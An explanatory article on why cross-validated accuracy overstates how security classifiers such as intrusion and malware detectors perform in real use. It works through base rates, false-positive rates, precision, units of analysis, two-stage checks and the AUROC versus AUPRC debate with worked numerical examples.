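# Why cross-validated accuracy overstates how security classifiers perform in use: base rates, class imbalance and chance baselines

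## What do the reported accuracy figures measure?

A security classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort items into malicious and benign. The items may be files, emails, web pages or records of network traffic. Malware detectors and phishing filters are security classifiers, as are many intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network or computer for signs of attack. Newer classifiers screen the prompts that users send to a language model for attempts to make it break its rules. Attackers also use classifiers. In website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper tries to tell from the pattern of someone's encrypted traffic whether that person is visiting one of a set of monitored pages.

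Researchers report very high scores for security classifiers. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) note that many malware studies report F1 scores (defined below; 1 is perfect) of up to 0.99. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists many papers with accuracies near 99%, and one with a test accuracy of 100%. Yet, as Campos points out, real intrusions remain frequent, and defenders often discover them only after weeks or months.

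The scores also conflict. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, compares three individually careful studies of intrusion-detection algorithms. In one, random forests, which combine many decision trees, beat two kinds of neural network by 99.9% to 98%. In another, a different neural network comes first, and in the third, recurrent networks do. Le attributes the disagreement to how the tests were run, because the studies differ in every design choice known to change a score by more than the margins between the algorithms. A reader of such a figure therefore needs to know what the researchers counted, and on which items.

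### From a score to an alarm

Most classifiers give each item a score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that look more like the malicious examples. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, for example, catches more attacks but also flags more harmless files.

A detector's threshold affects both its missed detections and its false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) states that in intrusion detection, both rates must come from the same detector, decision rule and test set. Otherwise an author could combine the detection rate from a low threshold with the false-alarm rate from a high one, and report performance that no actual detector achieved.

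In a large organisation, the alarm usually goes to a person. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems. In most of these centres, software combines alerts and logs from many tools into alarms, and an analyst decides whether each alarm is real. One interviewee described a customer who sold what the interviewee thought was a fold-down table. Every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input, because the order contained the words "drop table", which are also a command for deleting data.

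### Four outcomes and five measures

Each item is either malicious (a positive) or benign (a negative), and the classifier either flags it or lets it pass. That makes four possible outcomes:

- A true positive (TP) is a malicious item that the classifier flags.
- A false negative (FN) is a malicious item that it lets pass.
- A false positive (FP) is a benign item that it flags.
- A true negative (TN) is a benign item that it lets pass.

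The example from here on is an invented detector that flags 90% of malicious items and 1% of benign ones at its chosen threshold. Its developers test it on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign items and count 900 true positives, 100 false negatives, 10 false positives and 990 true negatives. All the usual measures can be calculated from those four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result on the balanced test |
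|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR), also called recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 900 / 1,000 = 0.90 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10 / 1,000 = 0.01 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 900 / 910 = 98.9% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 1,890 / 2,000 = 94.5% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.942 |

The FPR divides the number of false positives by the number of benign items, whether or not they raised an alarm. The share of alarms that are false divides the same number by the total number of alarms, so it equals one minus the precision. The two are close on the balanced test, where the FPR is 1.0% and 10 of the 910 alarms (1.1%) are false, so a reader who confuses them there is unlikely to notice the mistake.

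When threats are rare, a detector can have a low false positive rate (FPR) even though most of its alarms are false. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes an imaginary cargo scanner that checks 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It raises 590 alarms, 90 of them for real threats. The scanner thus catches 90% of the threats and has an FPR of only 5% (500 of 10,000 harmless items), but about 85% of its alarms are false (500 of 590). Cazares calls the rates that divide by the number of threats or harmless items the developer's view, and the rates that divide by the number of alarms or non-alarms the operator's view.

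Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion, and "false alarm rate" is the most confusing term. Cazares uses it for the number of false alarms per unit of time, area or distance. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that some authors define it as FP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are false, and others as FN / (FN + TP), the share of attacks missed. *SoK* (2023), a careful review of intrusion detection for industrial systems, gives the correct formula for precision but describes recall in the sentence above it. Precision also has other names, including "positive predictive value" and, in Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the "Bayesian detection rate".

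Figures from practitioners need the same care. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." That is a share of alarms, whereas an FPR of 99% would mean that the tools flagged nearly every harmless event on the network. The figure is also a poor measure of how well the tools work, because many of those alarms were what another interviewee called benign triggers. In these cases, the rule matched exactly what it was written to detect, such as an outdated version of Java, but the organisation had a legitimate reason to leave things as they were.

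Accuracy and F1 each reduce the four counts to one number, and according to Le they dominate machine-learning work in security. Accuracy counts every correct decision equally. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, neither of which uses true negatives. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.55.

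Authors can also compute F1 for the benign class and then average the two scores, weighted by class size. This weighted F1 can be very different from the F1 for attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026), a study of detectors for hijacked computers that mine cryptocurrency, reports that tree-based models reached a weighted F1 of about 0.97 on a dataset in which attacks are rare. Their F1 for the attack class was 0.59 and their precision 0.43, so more than half of the events they flagged were harmless. On a dataset with nearly equal classes, the two F1 scores were almost the same. An F1 of 0.97 is therefore ambiguous unless the author says whether it is a weighted average or the score for attacks.

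### Cross-validation, step by step

A model that had memorised its training examples would score perfectly on them and fail on anything new, so researchers test on items left out of training. The simplest method is to set aside part of the dataset for testing. K-fold cross-validation splits the dataset into k parts and uses each part once as the test set. With k = 5 and a toy dataset of 20 files, ten malicious and ten benign, the procedure runs as follows.

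1. Shuffle the files and deal them into five groups, or folds, of four files each. Call the folds A to E.
2. Set fold A aside and train a model on the 16 files in the other four folds.
3. Run that model on the four files in fold A and record its accuracy.
4. Discard the model and repeat with fold B set aside, then C, D and E, training a new model each time.
5. Average the five accuracies.

Suppose the five models correctly classify 4, 3, 4, 4 and 3 of their four test files. Their accuracies are 100%, 75%, 100%, 100% and 75%, and the researcher reports the mean, 90%. The method is attractive because it uses every file for both testing and training, once for testing and four times for training.

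Researchers often add stratification, which gives each fold roughly the same mix of classes as the whole dataset. In the toy example, every fold would hold two malicious and two benign files. *Cross-validation*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, shows why this helps when one class is rare. It splits 50 items, five of them from the rare class, into three folds. Without shuffling or stratification, all five rare items fall into the last fold, whereas stratified folds hold one or two each. Campos describes stratified 10-fold cross-validation as common practice in intrusion-detection research.

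Stratification preserves the class proportions of the dataset, which reflect the decisions of whoever collected it. If half the collected files are malicious, about half of every test fold is malicious too, however rare malware is on the machines where the detector will run. Splitting the data differently can't add items that the collectors never gathered.

### What changes between the test and the field

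The base rate, π, is the share of items that are malicious in the population where the classifier is used. It varies widely between tasks. Kan and colleagues gathered estimates for Android apps of about 6% to 10% in industry and research reports, and up to 16.3% in one large public collection. In some records of software downloads, most items are malware.

Successful attacks on a well-defended network are very rare. Yang, Iyer and Wang obtained about 115 million alerts logged by one real operations centre from 2018 to 2022, a period with 11 known successful attacks. Precision can't be calculated from these two numbers, because one attack can set off many alerts and failed attacks set off alerts too, but they give a sense of how rare successful attacks are. UNSW-NB15, a popular public dataset for intrusion detection, has only about seven benign records for every attack, which Campos still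 considers a pronounced imbalance.

A prior shift is a change in the base rate alone. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes it as a change in the class probabilities but not in the distribution of features within each class. For example, an office undergoes a prior shift if it receives half as many phishing emails as last year, but of the same kinds and among the same volume of ordinary mail. Other authors call this label shift or target shift.

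Concept drift is a change over time in what malicious or benign items look like, or in how their features relate to the label. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any change over time in the statistical properties of the data. That definition would also include prior shift, which is better treated separately. In security, drift is partly deliberate. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites earlier research finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. A developer who does this can keep changing the program until the tools miss it.

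The example detector will run on a network that produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, so the base rate is 0.001. In the balanced test it was 0.5, 500 times as high. There are three gaps between the detector's results on that test, 94.5% accuracy and 98.9% precision, and its performance on this network, and closing one does not close the others.

The base rate in the field differs from the base rate in the test. Precision and accuracy would change even if attacks and harmless events looked the same in both settings, because these measures depend on the proportion of each class. Someone who knows the field's base rate can correct for this difference with arithmetic.

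The items themselves may differ between the test data and actual use, and no formula corrects for that. In use, a classifier has to handle new attacks, unfamiliar software and traffic from networks that the dataset doesn't cover. Random folds can hide this problem. A single attack campaign generates many closely related records of network traffic, as Campos explains, and shuffling scatters them across training and test sets, so the model is tested on near-copies of its training examples. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for faults of this general kind. In 90% of them, the data was at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem, and in 73%, training used at least some information that would not be available in practice.

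The test may also be too small to support the claim based on it. The example detector's FPR of 0.01 comes from ten mistakes on 1,000 benign items, and chance could easily have produced a few more or fewer. A test of that size is nearly useless for measuring much lower rates. A detector with a true FPR of one in 10,000 would produce no false positives on 1,000 benign items about 90% of the time, and its result would then be the same as that of a detector with an FPR 100 times lower.

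## Why can a detector with a low false-positive rate raise mostly false alarms?

Suppose the example detector still flags 90% of malicious events and 1% of benign ones when it runs on the live network. It catches 900 of the day's 1,000 attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 999,000 benign events, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Only 900 of the day's 10,890 alarms are real, so precision has fallen from 98.9% to 8.3%. The detector's error rates haven't changed, but there are now 999 benign events for every malicious one, so 1% of the benign events is far more than the number of attacks.

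### The precision formula

The same count works for any detector. Out of N items, πN are malicious, and the detector flags πN × TPR of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and it flags (1 − π)N × FPR of those. N cancels when these counts go into the definition of precision, which leaves:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of evidence given a cause into the probability of the cause given the evidence. The TPR is the probability of an alarm given an attack, while precision is the probability of an attack given an alarm.

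The formula is easier to use when written as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The left side is the number of true alarms for each false one. On the right, π / (1 − π) is the ratio of malicious to benign events, which depends on the network, and TPR / FPR depends on the detector. For the example detector, TPR / FPR is 90 wherever it runs. The balanced test had equal numbers of malicious and benign items, so the detector raised 90 true alarms for each false one. The network has one malicious event for every 999 benign ones, so the ratio of true to false alarms there is 90 / 999, or about one true alarm for every 11 false ones.

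Most people guess such results badly. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Psychologists call ignoring how common something is the base-rate fallacy. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky (1973), reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, people read personality sketches of individuals from a group of engineers and lawyers and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. They relied on how well the sketch fitted the stereotype, and the proportion of engineers in the group had little influence. Bar-Hillel (1980) argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* that people let the information that seems most relevant crowd out the rest, but also found that they do use a base rate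 that seems equally relevant. On this account, the base rate is easy to overlook when judging an alarm because it concerns the network in general, while the alarm concerns one particular event. Avoiding the fallacy would not reduce the number of false alarms the detector raises.

### Axelsson's small network

Axelsson applied this arithmetic to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999; longer version 2000). He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Its computers write about 1,000,000 audit records a day, logging what users and programs do. Axelsson had no measured attack rate, so he assumed two attempted intrusions a day. He estimated from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in logs that each would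 affect ten records. That gives 20 malicious records in 1,000,000, so π = 0.00002.

With a TPR of 1.0 and an FPR of 0.00001, precision is 66%. (The 1999 version misprints this as "0.66%".) Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each, so this FPR means one false alarm and two real ones a day. With the same FPR and a TPR of 0.7, which he thought more realistic, precision is 58%. At an FPR of 0.001, the site gets about 100 false alarms and at most two real ones a day, so precision is about 2%.

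Axelsson concluded that the FPR, not the TPR, limits what an intrusion detector can do. The TPR can't go above 1, so under the odds formula, raising it from 0.7 to 1 multiplies the number of true alarms per false alarm by only 1.43. Cutting the FPR to a tenth multiplies that number by ten. If the example detector caught all 1,000 attacks instead of 900, its precision would rise from 8.3% to 9.1%. Lowering its FPR from 1% to 0.1% at the same TPR would raise its precision to 47%.

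Precision alone is a poor target. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that precision reaches its maximum as the false-positive rate goes to zero, even if the true-positive rate also goes to zero. For example, a detector that flags one blatant attack a year and nothing else has perfect precision, even if it misses every other attack.

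An event that raises no alarm is still almost certainly benign. On the example network, 989,110 events raise no alarm each day, and 100 of them are malicious, or about one in 9,900. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse, because benign events are so common that it holds whatever the TPR. Even if the detector broke and never raised an alarm, any given event would be 99.9% likely to be benign. These probabilities apply to single events, however, and 100 undetected attacks a day could do a lot of damage.

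In the 2000 version, Axelsson compared his requirement, a TPR of 0.7 at an FPR of 0.00001, with published test results. Several detectors had FPRs 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms would be real on his imagined site. A few others came close to the requirement, including the best performer in a large evaluation that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Axelsson doubted that this detector's result would hold elsewhere. He suspected that the evaluators had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless background traffic, which would have made false alarms unusually easy to avoid.

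### How low must the false-positive rate be?

The formula also works in reverse. Someone who wants a precision of P can calculate the largest FPR that allows it:

largest FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P

For a precision of 50%, the last factor is 1, so the example detector needs an FPR of 0.9 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.0009, which is less than a tenth of its current 0.01. The table gives the highest allowable FPR for other precision targets, both on the example network and on Axelsson's site with a TPR of 0.7.

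| Wanted precision | Largest FPR, example network | False alarms a day, example network | Largest FPR, Axelsson's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0081 | 8,100 | 0.00013 |
| 50% | 0.0009 | 900 | 0.000014 |
| 90% | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.0000016 |
| 99% | 0.000009 | 9 | 0.00000014 |

These limits assume a fixed TPR, but raising the threshold to lower the FPR also lowers the TPR. If the example detector caught only 60% of attacks at the stricter threshold, the FPR limit for 50% precision would fall from 0.0009 to 0.0006. A detector can reach the limit only if its scores separate attacks well enough from the most suspicious benign items.

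Research detectors have often been far from such rates. Erbacher wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had FPRs of around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. At Axelsson's site, even a detector with an FPR of 0.1% would have a precision of about 2%.

### What counts as one item?

The base rate and the FPR in these calculations both depend on the unit that a detector's developers count, such as log records, network sessions or whole computers.

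Suppose Axelsson's site has 50 computers and each session, such as one login from start to finish, leaves 100 records. The day's two intrusions hit different computers. A detector flags all 20 malicious records and ten benign ones. The benign records come from ten harmless sessions on ten different computers, none of them hit by an intrusion. There are at least three ways to report the result.

| Unit | Units a day | Malicious units | Base rate | Benign units flagged | FPR | Precision |
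|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.00002 | 10 | 0.00001 | 67% |
| Session | 10,000 | 2 | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.001 | 17% |
| Computer | 50 | 2 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.21 | 17% |

The detector makes the same ten mistakes in every row, yet the FPR ranges from one in 100,000 to about one in five. Precision falls because the 20 correct flags merge into two intrusions while the ten mistakes stay separate. If one unusual but harmless program had caused all ten mistakes in a single session, they would have merged too, and precision per session would have been 67%. Counting by day makes the base rate 1, since every day includes an intrusion, so a detector that flagged every day would make no mistakes but would be useless.

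It is therefore a mistake to compare one detector's false-positive rate per record with another's rate per session, or to combine a per-record false-positive rate with a per-session base rate in the precision formula.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a critique of the DARPA evaluation, McHugh (2000) objects that DARPA set a goal of 0.1% for false alarms without specifying what the 0.1% was a share of. He calls this the unit of analysis problem and argues that the right unit is the body of data on which the detector bases one decision. For a program that searches for suspicious patterns in single packets, the small pieces in which networks carry data, the unit is the packet. For a program that follows a whole exchange between two computers, it is the session. The evaluators scored every detector by session, which suited some detectors better than others.

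The number of false alarms a detector raises per day depends on how busy the network is. McHugh suspected that the evaluation's simulated traffic averaged a few tens of kilobits per second. Traffic at an engineering school with about 1,000 workstations and servers was about 10 megabits per second. At megabit rates, he warned, the same detectors might raise ten to a hundred times as many false alarms a day. A bulletin by NIST (2003), the US standards agency, accordingly defines its false-alarm measure for a given environment and time frame.

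A detector that classifies small units, such as packets, can raise many false alarms even if its false-positive rate is low. Erbacher started from an organisation that received 2.5 terabytes of data a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the organisation would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation assumes that an analyst investigates each flagged packet separately. The organisation could need far fewer analysts if a tool combined the flagged packets from each session into one alarm. Erbacher considers session data less problematic and suggests removing repeated alerts.

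### When is low precision acceptable?

A detector with low precision can still be useful, because false alarms and missed attacks have different costs. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) proposed judging detectors by expected cost. If failing to respond to an intrusion costs C times as much as responding to a false alarm, responding to an alarm lowers expected cost whenever precision exceeds 1 / (C + 1). When C is 500, the value in their main example, that threshold is about 0.2%.

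They applied the method to a detector similar to one from the DARPA evaluation, where 43 of 660,000 sessions were intrusion attempts. With C at 500, the lowest-cost setting had a TPR of 0.72 and an FPR of 0.00015. By the precision formula, about three-quarters of the alarms at that setting are false, but responding to every alarm still costs less than ignoring them all. On the example network, where there are 11 false alarms for each true one, responding is worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than about 11 times as much as a false alarm.

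This reply is strong as long as each false alarm adds the same burden, however many there are, but a real team has limited hours. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the example detector's 10,890 daily alarms would take about 907 hours, or a full working day for 113 people. Axelsson's site at an FPR of 0.001 has much lower precision, about 2%, but only 102 alarms a day, which one person could check in eight and a half hours.

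Axelsson believed that frequent false alarms would teach the security officer to ignore every alarm, even if there was time to investigate them all. He assumed that people would tolerate at most 50% of alarms being false, and thought even that was generous. He acknowledged that no experiments had tested this in computer security, and relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills.

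*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) later tested part of this claim. Volunteers at a US university played junior analysts, and the researchers analysed results from 51 of them. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. One group's alarms included 25 false ones, and the other's included 43. The volunteers did not know the proportion in advance or receive feedback during the main task.

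| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks passed on to a senior analyst | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Precision of the alarms passed on | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Minutes taken | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount in the share of attacks they caught. Most of the large drop in precision follows from the base rate rather than from worse judgment. Judging by the medians, volunteers in the 50% group escalated about 83% of the real attacks and 21% of the false alarms. At the same rates, seven real attacks and 43 false alarms would give a precision of about 39%, not far above the 33% observed. The mean share of correct decisions was also almost identical, at 75% and 76%. The clearest effect on the volunteers was that the group with more false alarms took about 40% longer.

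These results count against the idea that people quickly stop taking alarms seriously once most are false. Each session lasted only about an hour, so the results are weak evidence about what happens after months on the job. They also don't cover the most extreme conditions. The paper cites an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people missed more malicious emails when 99% of the messages were harmless.

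Living-off-the-Land attacks use programs already on the victim's computer, so their commands can look like ordinary administration. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for such commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They still recommend accepting more false positives and having analysts sift through them, because stricter models might miss real attacks. This is reasonable for organisations with enough analysts, but others may silence recurrent false alarms by writing exceptions into their detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist. If an exception also covers an attacker's behaviour, the rules could therefore keep missing that behaviour for a long time.

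Defenders can also choose a response between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a defender should wait before acting on an alarm about a user. In simulations, a simplified version of the resulting policy did better than several rules in common use.

### How much does a second check help?

Many systems pass a detector's alarms to a second detector or a person. This second check is easier because attacks are much more common among alarms than among all events. On the example network, the base rate rises from 0.1% among all events to 8.3% among the first detector's alarms.

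Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the real attacks that reach it and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. The day's results would then be as follows.

1. The first detector flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 benign events.
2. The second check confirms 810 of the 900 attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 benign events.
3. The analyst receives about 910 alarms, of which 89% are real.

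The second check lowers the detection rate. The two stages together catch 81% of attacks, because the first detector misses 100 and the second check wrongly dismisses another 90.

The gain in precision depends on the second check having an FPR of 1% on the events that the first detector flags. If its developers measured that rate on ordinary benign events, it may not apply here, because benign events that looked malicious to the first detector may well look malicious to the second for the same reason. A customer's order for a "drop table" could fool any two tools that search text for database commands. If the second check confirms half of the first detector's false alarms, 4,995 of them remain alongside the 810 real attacks, and precision is only 14%. To reach 50%, it must dismiss about 92% of the first detector's false alarms. Estimating precision therefore requires measuring the second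 check's FPR on benign events that the first detector has flagged.

A second check helps most when it uses information that the first did not. In the login experiment, the volunteers could see how likely a user was to have connected through a virtual private network, which can make someone appear to be in another city. A detector that looked only at distance and time could not have distinguished such a connection from a login that really came from another city.

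Screening can also come before the detector. Critics of Axelsson argued that a system can discard most packets just by checking their protocol, and analyse only the rest. If it keeps 1% of packets and wrongly flags 0.1% of those, it raises about one false alarm per 100,000 original packets, the rate Axelsson required. McHugh partly accepted this objection and suspected that such screening could be almost 100% accurate. But screening only works if the discarded packets contain hardly any attacks.

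Two detectors don't have to work as successive filters. Ulvila and Gaffney compared responding only when both raise an alarm with responding when either does. If the detectors make their errors independently, the two rules have these rates:

| Rule | Combined TPR | Combined FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Respond only if both raise an alarm | TPR₁ × TPR₂ | FPR₁ × FPR₂ |
| Respond if either raises an alarm | 1 − (1 − TPR₁) × (1 − TPR₂) | FPR₁ + FPR₂ − FPR₁ × FPR₂ |

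Requiring both alarms gives much higher precision, but responding to either alarm had the lowest expected cost in their main example. That example assumed two detectors as good as the one above, the DARPA base rate, and a missed intrusion costing 500 times as much as a false alarm. Responding to either alarm cut the expected cost to less than a third of the cost with one detector. It also raised the TPR from 0.72 to 0.92 but roughly doubled the FPR, so precision fell from about 24% to 17%.

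## Which performance measures change with the share of attacks in the test set?

Common measures besides precision also change when the example detector moves from the balanced test to the live network, and one of them improves.

| Measure | Balanced test (50% malicious) | Live network (0.1% malicious) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | 0.89 | 0.27 |
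| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Accuracy is a weighted average of the detector's success rates on the two classes. If π is the share of malicious items in whichever set is being measured, then:

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

The detector correctly classifies 90% of malicious items and 99% of benign ones. The balanced test weights these rates equally, so accuracy is 94.5%. On the network, 99.9% of events are benign, so accuracy rises to almost 99%. It would still be 98.9% if the detector missed every attack. For a detector with the opposite strengths, a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 10%, accuracy would fall from 94.5% to 90%.

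Accuracy can rise while precision falls sharply because accuracy depends on false alarms as a share of all events, while precision depends on them as a share of all alarms. The network's 9,990 false alarms are about 1% of its 1,000,000 events but 92% of its 10,890 alarms.

F1 falls along with precision, since true negatives can't prop it up. In terms of the TPR and FPR:

F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR × (1 − π) / π)

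The last term in the denominator is 0.01 on the balanced test and 9.99 on the network.

The MCC is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each item: whether it is malicious and whether the detector flags it. It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 if the flags are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every decision is wrong. The usual formula is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

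If q is the share of all items that the detector flags, this is the same as:

MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

The first factor is 0.89 in both settings. The square root is about 1 on the balanced test, where the detector flags 45.5% of items and 50% are malicious. It falls to 0.30 on the network because the detector flags 1.09% of events but only 0.1% are malicious.

Arp and colleagues recommend the MCC when a dataset contains an unrealistically large share of attacks, because precision and recall can then be misleading. The MCC uses all four counts, but it doesn't correct for the inflated share, so the example detector's 0.89 is a very poor forecast of its MCC on the network.

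### What stays fixed, and on what condition?

The TPR depends only on malicious items and the FPR only on benign ones, so a change in the base rate π alone (a pure prior shift) leaves both unchanged. It also leaves balanced accuracy unchanged, because balanced accuracy is the mean of the TPR and the true-negative rate (1 − FPR).

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold, doesn't change with the share of attacks either. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Each comparison uses one item from each class, so the relative sizes of the classes don't matter. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, where each classifier's median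 AUROC stayed the same in simulations with one, nine and 99 negatives for every positive.

These measures can therefore be compared across test sets with different shares of attacks, but none of them shows how many alarms will be false. Combining the TPR and FPR at one threshold with a base rate gives the precision at that threshold. An AUROC can't be used this way because it summarises performance across all thresholds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

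The mix of easy and hard items within each class must also stay the same. Suppose 10% of the benign items in the test set resemble attacks, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of those and none of the others. Its FPR is 1%. If 20% of the network's benign events resemble attacks, the FPR doubles to 2% and precision falls from 8.3% to 4.3%. Researchers who add thousands of obviously harmless files to make a test set more realistic will lower the FPR and raise the AUROC without improving the detector.

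An example from biology shows how large the effect can be. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) tested programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate other genes. The negatives in one test set were shuffled versions of real microRNA sequences, and those in the other were candidates from a roundworm's genome that another program had picked out as likely functional RNA. The AUROC of the program MiRFinder fell from 0.992 on the first set to 0.772 on the second, while RNAmicro's rose from 0.858 to 0.886. These AUROCs changed because the two sets contained different sequences. The second set also had far more negatives per positive, but that alone can't change an AUROC.

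### AUROC or AUPRC?

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Many researchers prefer the AUPRC to the AUROC when positives are rare.

In an influential paper, Saito and Rehmsmeier argued for using precision-recall curves. They simulated a classifier on two datasets with 1,000 positives each, one with 1,000 negatives and the other with 10,000. At one point on the ROC curve, the classifier found 500 true positives in both datasets, but it produced 160 false positives in the first and 1,600 in the second. The ROC curve was the same for both, but precision at that point fell from about 76% to 24%. They also simulated two classifiers that had the same AUROC, 0.8, but different AUPRCs, because one placed many more positives at the very top of its ranking.

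Arp and colleagues make a similar argument for security. In their example, a detector's ROC curve looks excellent, but about half of its alarms are false. They recommend precision and recall when attacks are rare, but still consider the AUROC useful for comparing detectors.

Later papers often state the case more strongly. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which cites Saito and Rehmsmeier, warns that abundant normal samples may dominate the AUROC, but their number alone can't cause this, because the AUROC averages over pairs with one item from each class. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives a sounder and more familiar reason for caution, which is that a low FPR can still mean many false positives.

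McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that the AUPRC is not generally better for imbalanced data. Their first theorem expresses both areas in terms of the FPR. Set the threshold at the score of each malicious item in turn, and call that threshold t. Let q(t) be the share of all items that score above it. Then:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

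AUPRC = 1 − average of (1 − π) × FPR(t) / q(t)

The second line averages the share of alarms that are false at threshold t. Dividing by q(t) gives more weight to false positives at high thresholds, where the detector flags few items.

Their second theorem concerns the smallest ranking mistake, in which a benign item sits directly above a malicious one. Correcting any such mistake raises the AUROC by the same amount, but it raises the AUPRC more if the mistake was higher in the ranking. Suppose a detector ranks ten files, eight benign (B) and two malicious (M), and puts the malicious ones second and fourth. The table uses average precision, a common way to calculate the AUPRC that averages the precision at each malicious file's position.

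| Ranking, highest score first | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| B M B M B B B B B B | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| M B B M B B B B B B (first pair corrected) | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| B M M B B B B B B B (second pair corrected) | 0.88 | 0.58 |

A third theorem shows that the AUPRC can favour the group with the higher base rate when the data combines groups with very different base rates. If the scores are accurate probabilities in the low-rate group, and positives there are rare enough, the correction that most improves the AUPRC will lie entirely within the other group. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting models by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and one selection procedure lowered the AUROC of the 1% group. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar base rates and clearer where the rates differed more. The same could happen in malware detection if a dataset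 combined apps from a store with a lot of malware and apps from a store with little.

McDermott and colleagues also searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the AUPRC superior for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

Saito and Rehmsmeier's first argument shows that a ROC curve can mislead a reader who forgets the base rate, but not that the area under a precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a better way to choose between detectors. As Richardson and colleagues note, a reader who knows the class ratio can calculate precision at any point on a ROC curve from the TPR and FPR. Saito and Rehmsmeier's second argument is about which errors matter, and it doesn't depend on imbalance, since the AUPRC also separated their two classifiers on the balanced dataset.

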